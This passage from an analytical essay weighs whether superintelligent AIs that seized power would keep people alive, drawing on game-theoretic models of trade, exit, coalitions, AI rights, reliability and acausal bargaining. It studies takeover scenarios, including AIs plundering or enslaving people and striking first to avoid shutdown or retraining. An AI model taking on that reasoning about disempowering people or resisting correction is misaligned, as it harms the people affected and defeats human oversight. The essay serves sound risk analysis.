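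A single superintelligence also might not need many people. Cotra and Lee discuss a stage at which an AI does the thinking and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered across the world. If a machine at a mine in Chile needs human help, someone has to be there. Even fifty million people would be less than 1 percent of those now alive. Thompson treats humanity as a single producer, so we can't use his model to predict what would happen to people whose work the AI didn't need.

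### Payment in advance

An AI that plans to take from people only once has no future taxes to protect. Thompson gives the example of many AIs with weak claims to the same zinc, but a lone AI about to leave the Earth would be in much the same position. He argues that people could still get such an AI to trade by refusing to produce anything worth stealing until it had paid them. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

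In this version, people move first and choose whether to produce a large surplus of zinc or only enough for themselves. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it, because stealing is worth more than trading. If they don't, there is so little to steal that the AI would do better to ignore them and use its energy elsewhere. The AI could also pay them now for zinc to be delivered later.

Let E be the value of the traded zinc to the AI, let I be what the AI gains by ignoring people, and let β be its patience over the time until delivery. The AI pays in advance if βE ≥ I, that is, if β ≥ I/E. For example, if the zinc is worth 5 and ignoring people is worth 3, the AI pays whenever β is at least 0.6. If ignoring people is worth 4.5, β has to be at least 0.9. If ignoring them is worth more than 5, the AI never pays. People foresee this, so they produce only what they need for themselves unless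 the AI pays first.

Thompson assumes that people would deliver the zinc once the AI had paid, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. But his payoffs don't include the work that people would save by not delivering. If avoiding that work was worth more to them than what the AI could take back, they would keep the payment and produce nothing, so an AI that expected this wouldn't pay.

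A more serious difficulty is that the AI can choose only among stealing finished zinc, trading and ignoring people. Nobody can steal zinc that hasn't been produced, but an AI with its own machines could take the ore, the mines and the land. It might also force people to work, and Thompson himself thinks enslavement fits his framework. Refusing to produce is therefore a threat only if the AI needs people to produce and can't compel them.

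Thompson suggests that people bribe AIs that harm them as a side effect, such as by polluting. He says that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay. Greater danger does make people more willing to pay, but it doesn't give them more to offer. They would still need something that the AI wanted and could neither take nor make for itself.

Thompson concludes that an AI would plunder people completely only if they can't punish it, they can't leave, and it is impatient. But under his own inequality, patience doesn't protect people once the AI gains more from replacing them than from taxing them. The model does give a good reason why a lone AI might keep people while it still depended on their work.

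### Backup and knowledge

People might also be useful in an emergency. In a scenario from a blogger writing as A. Nobody, an AI keeps a small human population as caretakers who could repair its systems if a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse disabled its machines. Human bodies would survive such an event, and people are good at improvising. The AI would keep them comfortable so that they wanted to preserve it, but it would also watch them closely and control how many children they had.

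A single superintelligence might keep people as caretakers to repair it after a disaster. But it could almost certainly design backup systems of its own, and it might not accept even a small risk of rebellion. The plan also makes the caretakers depend on the AI for everything, so that they have a reason to repair it. People who depended on it for food might not live long enough after a disaster to finish the repairs. They would need their own farms, tools and training, which would make them more dangerous to the AI.

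A lone AI could instead store spare machines deep underground, switched off and shielded, or spread its equipment over several planets so that no single flare could reach it all. Keeping people as well might still be worthwhile if it wanted a backup that could not fail in the same way as its machines. This advantage might matter most soon after the AI came to power, when its equipment was all in one place. Even then, a few thousand people would probably be enough.

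Knowledge differs from labour because people only have to hand it over once. An engineer who knows how to keep a particular machine running is valuable to an AI only until it has learned to do the same. Unwritten knowledge could therefore delay the replacement of people, but the AI would also need them less as it learned from them.

Knowledge about people themselves might stay useful for longer. Humanity is the only species known to have developed technology, so studying it could help an AI predict what other civilizations would be like, which might be very useful if the AI expected to meet any. There would also be a great deal to learn about how human societies change. But later discoveries would probably be worth less than the first ones, and records, brain scans and simulations could replace much of the work with living people. An AI might need to keep a few societies going to test its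 predictions, though it would have no reason to give the people in them good lives unless its experiments required that.

### Could other powers make people worth keeping?

An AI that had no use for people might still keep them because someone else cared about them. It might one day meet aliens who would give it resources in return for having kept people alive, or who would be more willing to cooperate with an AI that had spared its makers. Redwood Research estimates that sparing people would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, so even an unlikely reward could be worth pursuing. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that someone would give the AI a thousandth as much as it already had, the expected gain would be a billionth of its resources, about enough to make up for what it used to spare people.

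The other power might not have to meet the AI. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that people who survived elsewhere could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that seemed to have won couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations, and might spare people for that reason. A related idea is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each help the other because each predicts that the other will do the same.

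The essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* defends this kind of reasoning and traces the simulation idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom later discussed the idea briefly in his book *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture". Soares argues in a reply that decision theory won't save people in this way.

The prospect of trade with distant powers might not give the AI a reason to keep people. Those powers might prefer to spend their resources on something other than rescuing strangers, and the AI might not care about trades it could never confirm. A buyer might also be satisfied with minds stored on a computer. Redwood Research thinks storing them could take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources, so an AI that wanted only the payment would have little reason to keep living people unless the buyer insisted.

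Redwood Research puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people at about 85 percent, whether because of outside powers or because it cares about people itself. A commenter who broadly accepted its reasoning put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, most of it from possible trade with aliens. The commenter thought acausal trade with surviving humans would add only about 1 percent, because too few would have survived to have much to bargain with. Nobody has direct evidence about what distant powers would want, so these estimates mostly reflect different guesses about who else exists.

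This argument avoids the main weakness of the others, which is that an AI can replace a miner with a machine and an adviser with another AI. If an alien power wants humans in particular, a machine can't take their place. People would then be worth keeping even if they produced nothing and had nothing left to teach. But the AI would be sparing them because it wasn't sure that it was alone.

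## What changes when several AIs of similar strength compete?

An AI with rivals knows it is not alone, and how it treats people can affect its success against those rivals. People might take their output to another AI, help one AI prevail over another, be protected by an AI that cared about them, or own property under a law that the AIs themselves needed.

### AIs that block one another

Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that people would be safer with several AIs than with one, whether the AIs were friendly, dangerous or something in between. The dissertation has no formal model, and it assumes that no AI can destroy or control another. In the worst case, the AIs enslave people while people are useful, and later ignore them or kill any who get in the way. But killing everyone might help one AI more than the others,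 and the others would then have a reason to interfere. The AIs might also be too busy with one another to bother with people, who could use the time to regain some strength. Wu compares this to a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and a fisherman profits.

Unlike the fisherman, who could overpower either animal, people couldn't overpower either AI. An AI would also interfere with its rival to preserve the balance between them, rather than to protect people. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each hold half of the Earth, and clearing the people out of one half frees resources worth 10. If A clears its half, B falls behind by 10, so it has a reason to stop A. But B could also catch up by clearing its own half. The AIs would then be level again, each 10 better off, and no people would be left alive. B would have a good reason to protect the people in A's half only if stopping A was easier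 than copying it, or if A's half contained most of what was worth taking.

### Leaving for another AI

People have more influence if they can leave. In Thompson's version of the multi-AI scenario, several equally strong AIs hold separate areas. Each can take whatever it likes from the people in its own area, but nothing from the other AIs. If the local AI plunders people, they can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The local AI can avoid this by skimming, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay.

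Thompson assumes that people always leave for good if the local AI plunders them. A sufficiently patient AI then skims instead, under the same inequality that leads a single AI to tax people. With rivals, plundering lowers the AI's later takings because people go on to produce for somebody else, whereas with a single AI they produce less.

For example, suppose a local AI that plunders people takes 10 units a year from them, one that skims takes 3, and the rival takes 5. People would leave the plunderer for the rival but stay with the skimmer. The local AI could take almost 5 units a year without driving them away, or almost 7 if moving was a burden equivalent to another 2 units a year. How well the rival treats people therefore limits how badly the local AI can treat them. If the rival would also take 10, nobody has a reason to move.

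Thompson assumes that the rival takes less, and suggests in a footnote that it might have little demand for zinc, be more benevolent, or be comparatively good at stealing. Competition could also lead it to take less. A rival that has no people gets nothing from them, so it would do better to attract some by taking only 9. The local AI could respond by taking 8, the rival could go down to 7, and so on until neither gained much by going lower. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

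But these offers would work only if people believed them. A rival could break its promises once people had moved, just as a landlord can advertise a low rent and raise it after tenants move in. It would have a reason to keep its promises if the newcomers could leave again, or if it wanted to attract more people.

People would also need something valuable that they could move. In the model, people who leave take their productive capacity with them, but in practice a mine stays where it is. A miner could take skills and some tools, and a programmer could take nearly everything, but a farmer would have to leave the soil behind. Some people might stay at home and send their output elsewhere, as long as the local AI couldn't intercept it. What people moved would also have to be hard to replace. If machines could run the mine a week after the miners left, their departure would hardly hurt the AI.

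A bigger difficulty is that an AI able to take everything people own could probably also stop them from leaving. East Germany closed the border in Berlin in 1961 to keep people in, and it had far less power over them than a superintelligence would. People near a border would have the best chance of escaping, especially since a rival that wanted them would have a reason to help them across.

Thompson's model may understate the power of exit, because it counts what the local AI loses when people leave but not what the rival gains. If AIs A and B each have 50 units of strength and people who contribute 2 units move from A to B, A falls to 48 and B rises to 52, so A is 4 units behind after losing only 2. A might therefore want to keep people whose output it would hardly miss if it had no rivals.

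### Tipping the balance

When two AIs are close in strength, even a very weak group can decide which of them wins. Suppose A and B have 49 units of power each, people have 2, and a coalition needs more than 50 to win. The table shows which members each winning coalition needs, both in this case and when A has 60 and B has 38.

| Coalition | Total at 49, 49 and 2 | Members it needs | Total at 60, 38 and 2 | Members it needs |
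|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 49, loses | – | 60, wins | A |
| A and B | 98, wins | A and B | 98, wins | A |
| A and people | 51, wins | A and people | 62, wins | A |
| B and people | 51, wins | B and people | 40, loses | – |
| All three | 100, wins | None | 100, wins | A |

If AIs A and B have 49 units of strength each, people have 2, and a coalition needs more than half the total to win, each of the three is essential to two winning coalitions. By this count, which political scientists call the Banzhaf index, people have as much voting power as an AI more than 24 times as strong. If the split is instead 60, 38 and 2, A wins with or without help, so neither B nor people have any voting power. People also have none if A and B merge, because the merged AI has 98 units.

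People make a difference here only while the gap between the AIs is smaller than people's share of power. With 2 units, they stop mattering once A leads B by more than 2, and if they had only 0.02 units, a lead of more than 0.02 would be enough. People's share would probably shrink as the AIs built more machines, so the AIs would have to be more and more evenly matched for people to matter.

People's influence also depends on the number of AIs. If there were three AIs with 33, 33 and 32 units, any two of them could win without people, and one AI with people's support would still lose, so people would have no voting power. With four AIs at 24.5 each, two AIs would have 49 together and would again need people's 2 to win. A group could therefore gain or lose all its influence when another AI enters the contest, even if the group's own strength stays the same.

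Unlike a vote, a real conflict has no exact threshold, and the AIs might not know which of them was stronger. This makes a small group's influence smaller but more reliable. Suppose that A's lead over B is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 10, where a negative lead means that B is ahead. If people add their 2 units to A's side, A has a 60 percent chance of being stronger. If they add them to B's side, A's chance is 40 percent. Both AIs would have a reason to want people's help, even though it probably wouldn't be decisive. But if people had only 0.02 units, A's chance would be 50.1 percent with their help and 49.9 percent if they helped B, a difference that might not be worth much trouble to either AI.

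People would also have to act together, because if half of them joined each side, they would cancel out. Voting power doesn't guarantee a group a place on the winning side either, since A and B could make a deal with each other instead.

### A minority that cares

The AIs discussed so far don't care about people for their own sake. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider what would happen if a few did. They suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, it has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, but if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be. They think people are more likely to survive in the second case, with a tenth of the AIs as their advocates.

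If each AI has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, with ten AIs and about 88 percent with twenty. But developers might train their AIs on similar data with similar methods, and the AIs might then turn out aligned or misaligned together. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them are aligned and a 90 percent chance that none are, and adding more AIs doesn't change those odds.

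If a tenth of the AIs were aligned, how much they could do for people would depend on how the AIs competed. If the AIs divided the available resources in proportion to their strength, the aligned ones would get far more than they needed to keep everyone alive and comfortable. But if they competed until one AI had everything, the aligned ones would probably lose.

Aligned AIs might also give the indifferent ones a reason to treat people well. Suppose two indifferent AIs have 45 units of power each and an aligned AI has 10. The aligned AI could help either of the larger ones win and ask for people's safety in return. People would then have instrumental value to an indifferent AI even if they had nothing to offer it themselves, because it would lose an ally by harming them.

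Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people might have influence even when most of the AIs are misaligned, because small states can often exert influence by joining multilateral coalitions. But a small state's diplomats are about as intelligent as a large state's, while people bargaining with superintelligences might not be able to tell a good offer from a trick. The comparison works better if an aligned AI negotiates for them.

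Wu describes a similar alliance, in which people side with the AIs that support them against the AIs that want to remove people, and try to change the AIs that are only partly on their side. Wu grants that people might choose badly, but thinks having a choice is better than having none. This may be a good reason to prefer the multi-AI scenario, but it doesn't show that people are more likely to survive in it.

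Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see the main danger as a long war between AIs, in which people could die as civilian casualties even if many of the AIs were aligned. If such a war were likely enough, gambling on a single AI might be safer. They tentatively conclude that several AIs would be safer, but this depends heavily on how likely a long war would be, which they don't estimate.

### One law for AIs and people

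People might also be safe without helping anyone, if AIs needed a system of law among themselves and the same law protected people. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in a blog post quoted on Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*. He compares living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't expect to have many skills to sell, so they mostly care whether the country will respect their property. If robots kept the peace with people by the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they already owned.

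Hanson's argument requires much less of people than the others do, since it applies even if they produce nothing and can't affect the balance of power between AIs. People must own property when the AIs take over, and an AI must expect that seizing that property would weaken a law that protects it from its rivals.

Salib and Goldstein's law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from the opposite direction, proposing that human law protect AIs by giving them the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. The purpose is people's safety, not the AIs' welfare. At present, a company owns its AI and may shut it down or retrain it at any time. A misaligned AI would therefore have a reason to disempower people before they could stop it, and people who expected this would have a reason to act first.

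The model is a game between "humans" and "AIs", in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Each cell of the table lists the payoff to humans first and the payoff to AIs second.

| Without rights | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 1000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5000 instead of 3000 if it is peaceful. So both attack and get 1000 each, although they would have got 3000 each by leaving one another alone.

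A contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on many small contracts that a court can enforce, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their example, every trade gives each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it would have by attacking.

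| With rights | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| People trade | 0, 5000 | More than 5000 each |

Each side now does best by trading, but only if it believes that the other will trade too, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still control the AIs completely, because giving up some of the benefits of control would show that people were sincere.

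The paper supports the model with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism more plausible, but they come from groups of people with similar abilities, none of which could replace the others with machines.

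The result also depends on how much the AI discounts future trades. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, trading forever is worth 3000, so more trades can't make it better than attacking. δ could be very close to 1 if the trades were minutes apart, so the model works best for an AI that trades with people constantly.

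There also can't be a known last trade. An AI that knew when its machines would be able to replace people would have a reason to attack then, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to attack earlier. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed end. They argue that people could remain useful indefinitely if the AI was short of computer chips, which people don't need to live. If it was short of energy, it would do better to let people starve and use the energy itself.

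Their proposal is mainly for AIs of roughly human ability. They accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat people with almost no effort or losses and had nothing to gain from trading with them. A superintelligence might well meet both conditions, though they think an AI might have to be very powerful to do so.

The model treats all AIs as one player, so it also leaves out rivalry between them, which could change the payoffs even without trade. Suppose that fighting people would expose an AI to attack by another AI, reducing the value of a successful attack on peaceful people from 5000 to 2500. The AI would then do better to leave them alone and get 3000, as long as it didn't expect them to attack. An AI that depended on human power plants or data centers would also gain less by attacking the people who ran them, until it could run without them.

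Humans also compete with one another. A company might hesitate to shut down its own misaligned AI if it feared a competitor would overtake it. This makes people less likely to attack the AI, which gives the AI less reason to strike first. But it also means the company might leave a dangerous AI running.

### Would the law include people?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting people's. If you saw a man taking eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. People didn't respect the property rights of dodos, and until fairly recently they often didn't respect those of people from other cultures.

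They also argue that AIs might not worry when one of them breaks a promise to people, because they might have other ways to tell whether it can be trusted. One AI might be able to inspect another's mind to check whether it was honest, or AIs might redesign themselves so that others could verify their intentions. An AI could then know that another would steal from people but not from AIs.

The reply is strong because people and AIs are so easy to tell apart. Societies have often protected their own members' property while taking outsiders' land. Hanson's argument works only if taking people's property would also harm some of the AIs.

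An AI might object to a rival seizing people's property if people and AIs had enough dealings with each other. If AI B had lent money to a human-owned company and AI A seized the company's factories, for example, B would lose its loan. A historian quoted by Salib and Goldstein describes something like this in Portugal, where foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't recover their loans if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower.

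AIs could avoid this problem by compensating one another. A might pay B for the lost loan and keep the factories, or all the AIs might agree to cancel people's property rights on the same day and settle the debts among themselves. Debts and contracts would therefore make it harder to exclude people, but not impossible. They would protect people best when settling them took more resources than the property was worth.

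Yudkowsky and Soares think a law leaving most property in human hands would be unstable anyway. They imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board marked with options. The human residents would predictably take over, though nobody could say exactly when or how.

However, the mice own most of the city, while Hanson's retirees might own very little of the AIs' world. An AI would gain less by taking a small share than a large one, so people might be safer if they owned just enough to live on. But a small share isn't necessarily safe, since the hen loses her eggs even though she has only a few.

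### What people would have to hold

This depends on people having something that an AI wants or fears and can't simply take. Legal title is the weakest asset on its own, because a deed is useful only if someone powerful will enforce it. Title could still matter if AIs used the same records to settle disputes among themselves, or if an aligned AI insisted on honoring it.

Land is valuable to almost any AI, and it stays behind when people leave. An AI that wants only the land therefore has no reason to keep its owners, unless they can help defend it or they know how to run what is on it and the AI doesn't. Otherwise, two rival AIs might fight over inhabited land in much the same way as they would over empty land.

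Running infrastructure gives people more influence, at least for a while, because those who run a power plant can also damage it. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. The threat of destruction can protect even a side that is almost certain to lose. An AI with a 99 percent chance of winning could expect 79.2 percent of the resources from fighting, so it would do better to let people keep any share below 20.8 percent. If the war would destroy only 1 percent, that limit would fall to about 2 percent.

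One proposal is that people could prepare a system for crippling the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Using it would hurt AIs much more than people. The system might be more effective with several AIs, because the AI that provoked its use could fall behind rivals that had their own chip supplies. But an AI could disable the system before attacking, and the threat would weaken as AIs built factories that people couldn't reach.

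Labor is the easiest asset for people to withhold, and skilled workers who leave can take much of its value with them. Until machines replace these workers, rivalry might make their labor matter more, since an AI in a close contest could lose if they left. Rivalry would also give the AI a strong reason to build those machines quickly.

People can also give an AI legitimacy by accepting its right to govern them, or withhold it. Soldiers, officials and engineers who accept an AI's authority need less guarding and are less likely to help its rivals. An AI can't get this acceptance just by seizing a building, though it might be very good at persuasion. But legitimacy is valuable only while people's cooperation makes a difference. If machines had already replaced the soldiers, officials and engineers, an indifferent AI would gain very little by winning them over.

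## Why would it matter that a human group is predictable?

An AI can plan around what people offer only if it knows what they will do. A power plant whose staff might walk out during a contest could be worse than no plant, because the AI would have relied on it and made no other arrangements. An AI choosing allies would therefore care how a group would behave as well as what it had to offer.

### Four kinds of predictability

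Suppose a town runs a power plant that supplies an AI. The town is easy to forecast if the AI can predict what the people there will do, even when it's something the AI won't like, such as a strike every January. The town keeps agreements if it supplies power for as long as it promised, even if a rival offers more. It follows a known conditional policy if, for example, everyone knows that the power will stop the day after a missed payment and return once the AI has paid. And it is easy to control if the AI can get whatever it wants from the town, perhaps by threatening to cut off the water.

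A group can have any of these qualities without the others. A habitual cheat is predictable but doesn't keep agreements. An AI might be unable to predict how a town's residents will spend the weekend but still be able to rely on the town for electricity. A town that always punishes missed payments is predictable but hard to control. The caretakers in the earlier scenario, who depended on an AI for everything, would be easy to control, but perhaps only until they found another source of food.

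A group that is easy to control is useful to an AI, but the AI doesn't have to offer it anything. People get something in return only if they could have withheld their help, so the argument about rivals applies only to groups that keep agreements or follow a known policy by choice.

### What is reliability worth?

Suppose that relying on a group is worth 10 to an AI if the group does what it promised and −20 if it doesn't, and that the AI could get a safe 4 by doing without the group. If the group keeps its promise with probability p, relying on it is worth on average

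10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

This is more than 4 only if p is above 0.8, so the AI would not deal with a group that kept three promises out of four.

Rivalry could raise this threshold, because a rival might exploit a broken promise. If a broken promise were worth −50 instead of −20, the AI would rely only on groups more than 90 percent reliable. A close contest may therefore make dependable people more valuable and everyone else useless as allies.

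Being predictable can partly make up for being unreliable. Suppose the AI gains 10 when it relies on a group that keeps its promise, loses 20 when the group breaks it, and gains 4 if it takes a safe option instead. If a group keeps only 60 percent of its promises but the AI can always tell in advance which ones, it can rely on the group for those and take the safe option otherwise, for an average of 7.6. Relying on a group that keeps 90 percent of its promises but fails without warning averages only 7.

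### Allies with good and bad records

Governments face a similar choice when they look for allies, and reliable states seem to find them more easily. Crescenzi and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, used data on alliances from 1816 to 2000 and found that a reputation for upholding agreements made a state significantly more likely to join later alliances. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, also found that these reputations affect who forms alliances and how states behave in disputes.

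A single broken promise doesn't always count heavily against a state. LeVeck and Narang (2017) found in *How International Reputation Matters* that states were more willing to ally with a country that had broken an agreement when many others were doing the same than with one that had broken its word in easier times. Breaking an agreement when many others do is weak evidence of how a country will act in normal conditions.

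Unreliable states still find allies. In *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, Narang and LeVeck (2019) argue that governments treat such allies as risky investments and spread the risk. Governments tend to put unreliable allies in alliances with several members, where one desertion does less damage, and governments with an unreliable ally sign more alliances overall.

AIs could spread their risks in the same way. If three human groups each have a 60 percent chance of keeping a promise, and their failures are independent, there is about a 94 percent chance that at least one will keep it. An AI that needed only one group to keep its promise could rely on the three together, although it wouldn't rely on any one alone. Reliability would then matter less when an AI had many groups to choose from. But the failures might not be independent, since a famine or a persuasive rival could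 affect all three groups at once.

States judge one another by their records because they can't see one another's intentions. An AI that could forecast people's behavior directly would rely less on their record, so a group with a bad past but good reasons to stay loyal might still find an ally. *Fighting to Be Friends*, a formal study of alliances, shows that a would-be ally can reassure a doubtful patron through its treatment of third parties, for instance by taking a hard line with the patron's enemies. This can lead to wars that wouldn't otherwise happen. If an AI could already predict that people would be loyal, they wouldn't need to fight a rival AI to prove it.

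### The promise not to sue

The Amish are a Christian community in North America who avoid much modern technology but go to hospitals. They reportedly pay lower medical fees, partly because hospitals know they won't sue.

For *Sharing the Load*, Rohrer and Dundes (2016) interviewed 11 Amish adults in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, about how the community pays for treatment. Its aid program negotiates discounts with hospitals, which have reason to agree because the Amish normally pay within 30 days, create less paperwork, and can assure the hospital that it won't face a lawsuit. According to Slate Star Codex's *The Amish Health Care System* (2020), elders sometimes formally promise that no member of their congregation will ever sue for malpractice. The blog Bayesian Investor says a hospital can believe them because an Amish community will reliably expel anyone who starts a lawsuit.

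The economist Thomas Schelling analysed promises of this kind in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argued that people can gain bargaining power by limiting what they can do later. One of his examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued, which lets the company borrow money because lenders know they could take it to court. The Amish also gain by limiting themselves, in their case by giving up the right to sue. The same reasoning applies to threats. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight.

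It is hard to tell how much of the Amish discount comes from their promise not to sue, because they also bargain as a group and pay cash. A hospital chief executive told ABC News, in *How Are the Amish Lowering Health-Care Costs?*, that some Amish patients bring a box of dollar bills to settle the whole account. Slate Star Codex puts the discounts at 50 to 66 percent of the list price, about what the public insurer Medicare gets without such a promise. Some hospitals refuse to go below the rates they already give insurers.

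The Amish can also go elsewhere for medical care. Families travel from Pennsylvania to Tijuana, Mexico, for cheaper treatment, and clinics there send salespeople to Amish country. A hospital that treated Amish patients carelessly because they never sued would risk losing them. If people gave up their means of retaliating against an AI and had no other AI to turn to, the AI would have no such reason to treat them well.

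AIs might also have a much stricter standard of reliability. Bayesian Investor wonders whether they would hesitate to make contracts with someone who had once missed a deadline by five seconds. A group could have an excellent reputation among people and still look careless to an AI used to dealing with other AIs.

### Faithful to whom, and on what terms?

A human group can do very badly if it keeps its side of every bargain regardless of what the AI does. Suppose an AI and a human group play the earlier prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, with the payoffs divided by 1,000. Each gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the group always cooperates, the AI does best by defecting every time, so it gets 5 a round and the group gets nothing.

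Now suppose that the group cooperates until the AI defects, and then defects in every later round. An AI that always cooperates gets 3 a round. An AI that defects gets 5 once and 1 a round after that. With δ as the AI's patience from one round to the next, cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the AI cooperates if δ is at least 0.5. Both groups are completely predictable, but only the one with a conditional policy gives the AI a reason to cooperate.

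A more forgiving policy is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that it does very well against a wide variety of opponents. But with these payoffs, it requires a more patient AI than permanent punishment does. An AI that defects once and then cooperates again gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3, which is worthwhile if δ is below 2/3. Permanent punishment deters more, but a single misunderstanding would leave both sides with 1 a round forever.

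How well the policy works also depends on what the AI gets without the group's cooperation. If the AI gets r per round instead of 1, the condition becomes δ ≥ 2/(5 − r).

| AI's situation after losing the group's cooperation | r | Least δ at which the AI cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| A rival gains the group's help | −1 | 0.33 |
| The AI just does without it | 1 | 0.50 |
| Machines replace much of it | 2.5 | 0.80 |
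| Machines replace all of it | 3 | None |

These values of r are invented, but they illustrate how the same policy restrains a less patient AI when people can take their help to a competitor. Once machines do the work as well as people do, the policy no longer restrains any AI.

The AI also has to believe that the group will carry out its threat. In the game this is easy to believe, since the group gets 1 instead of 0 by defecting against an AI that defects. But a town that depended on the AI for food might give in. An AI that could predict the town's response would know whether the town was bluffing. That would help people who meant to resist, because they wouldn't have to prove it by making it impossible to back down, but it would hurt people who were bluffing.

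### When it is safer to be unpredictable

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to bargain over and a predictable player does badly. Suppose people are trying to leave an AI's territory by one of two roads, and the AI can guard only one. If they choose by tossing a coin that the AI can't see, it catches them half the time, even if it is superintelligent. If they take the north road 70 percent of the time, it guards that road and catches them 70 percent of the time. If it can forecast each choice, it catches them every time.

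Most dealings between people and an AI would be partly cooperative and partly zero-sum. For instance, both might want to defeat a rival AI, but each would also want a larger share of what they produced together. People would do best if the AI could predict what they would deliver but not how little they would accept in return.

The earlier example of exit shows what such a secret could be worth. A local AI could take almost 5 units a year before people left for a rival if moving was no burden, or almost 7 if moving was a burden equivalent to 2 units. Suppose the AI thinks the two cases are equally likely. Taking 5 keeps people there either way, while taking 7 has an even chance of driving them away and so brings in only 3.5 on average. The AI therefore takes 5, but it would take 7 if it could tell that moving was a burden.

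Unconditional loyalty also weakens a group's bargaining position. If two AIs have 49 units of power each and people have 2, people can decide the winner. But if everyone knows people will support AI A whatever happens, A can count on 51 units without offering them anything, and B has no reason to make an offer they'd refuse. Political parties sometimes neglect their most dependable voters for the same reason. A group has more influence if each AI knows the group will join whichever side treats it better and stay as long as that treatment lasts.

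An AI could exploit a group's known rule by giving people false information. Suppose a town cuts off power to any AI that breaks an agreement, and two rival AIs, A and B, both know this. B could forge evidence that A had broken an agreement, and the town would shut off A's power. The better B could predict what evidence would convince the town, the easier this would be. Such a rule protects people only if they can find out what actually happened.

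An AI that could model a group completely might also have less use for the group. If it already knew what advice people would give, it wouldn't need to ask them. Predictability would matter less for physical work, since even a perfect forecast of how a crew will repair a turbine doesn't repair it. It would also matter less if the group controlled something the AI couldn't seize.

### How well can AI predict people?

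Today's language models can predict many of a person's survey answers, but they are worse at predicting choices people make for real money. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the revised version of the study, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and some of their survey answers, and asked it to answer other questions as that person would.

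| Method of predicting an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with the person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting someone's answers from only their age, sex, politics and so on was hardly more accurate than assuming that they'd say what most people say. With the interview and survey answers, the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that assumption and the consistency of the person's own answers.

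The participants also played five economic games for money, including a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. The extra information didn't help here. The average error was 0.29 with it and 0.27 with demographic details alone, compared with 0.21 when people played again two weeks later. Compared with the real players, the simulated ones also acted more like people trying to earn as much as possible. These games are much closer than an opinion survey to the choice between standing by an ally and betraying it.

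Other studies of individuals suggest something similar. *Twin-2K-500* is a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. Researchers use it to build "digital twins", models that imitate particular people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins were 71.7 percent accurate, or about 88 percent as consistent with people's answers as people were with their own, but reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects examined. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large preregistered study of the same people, found that the twins differed too little from one another and relied on stereotypes.

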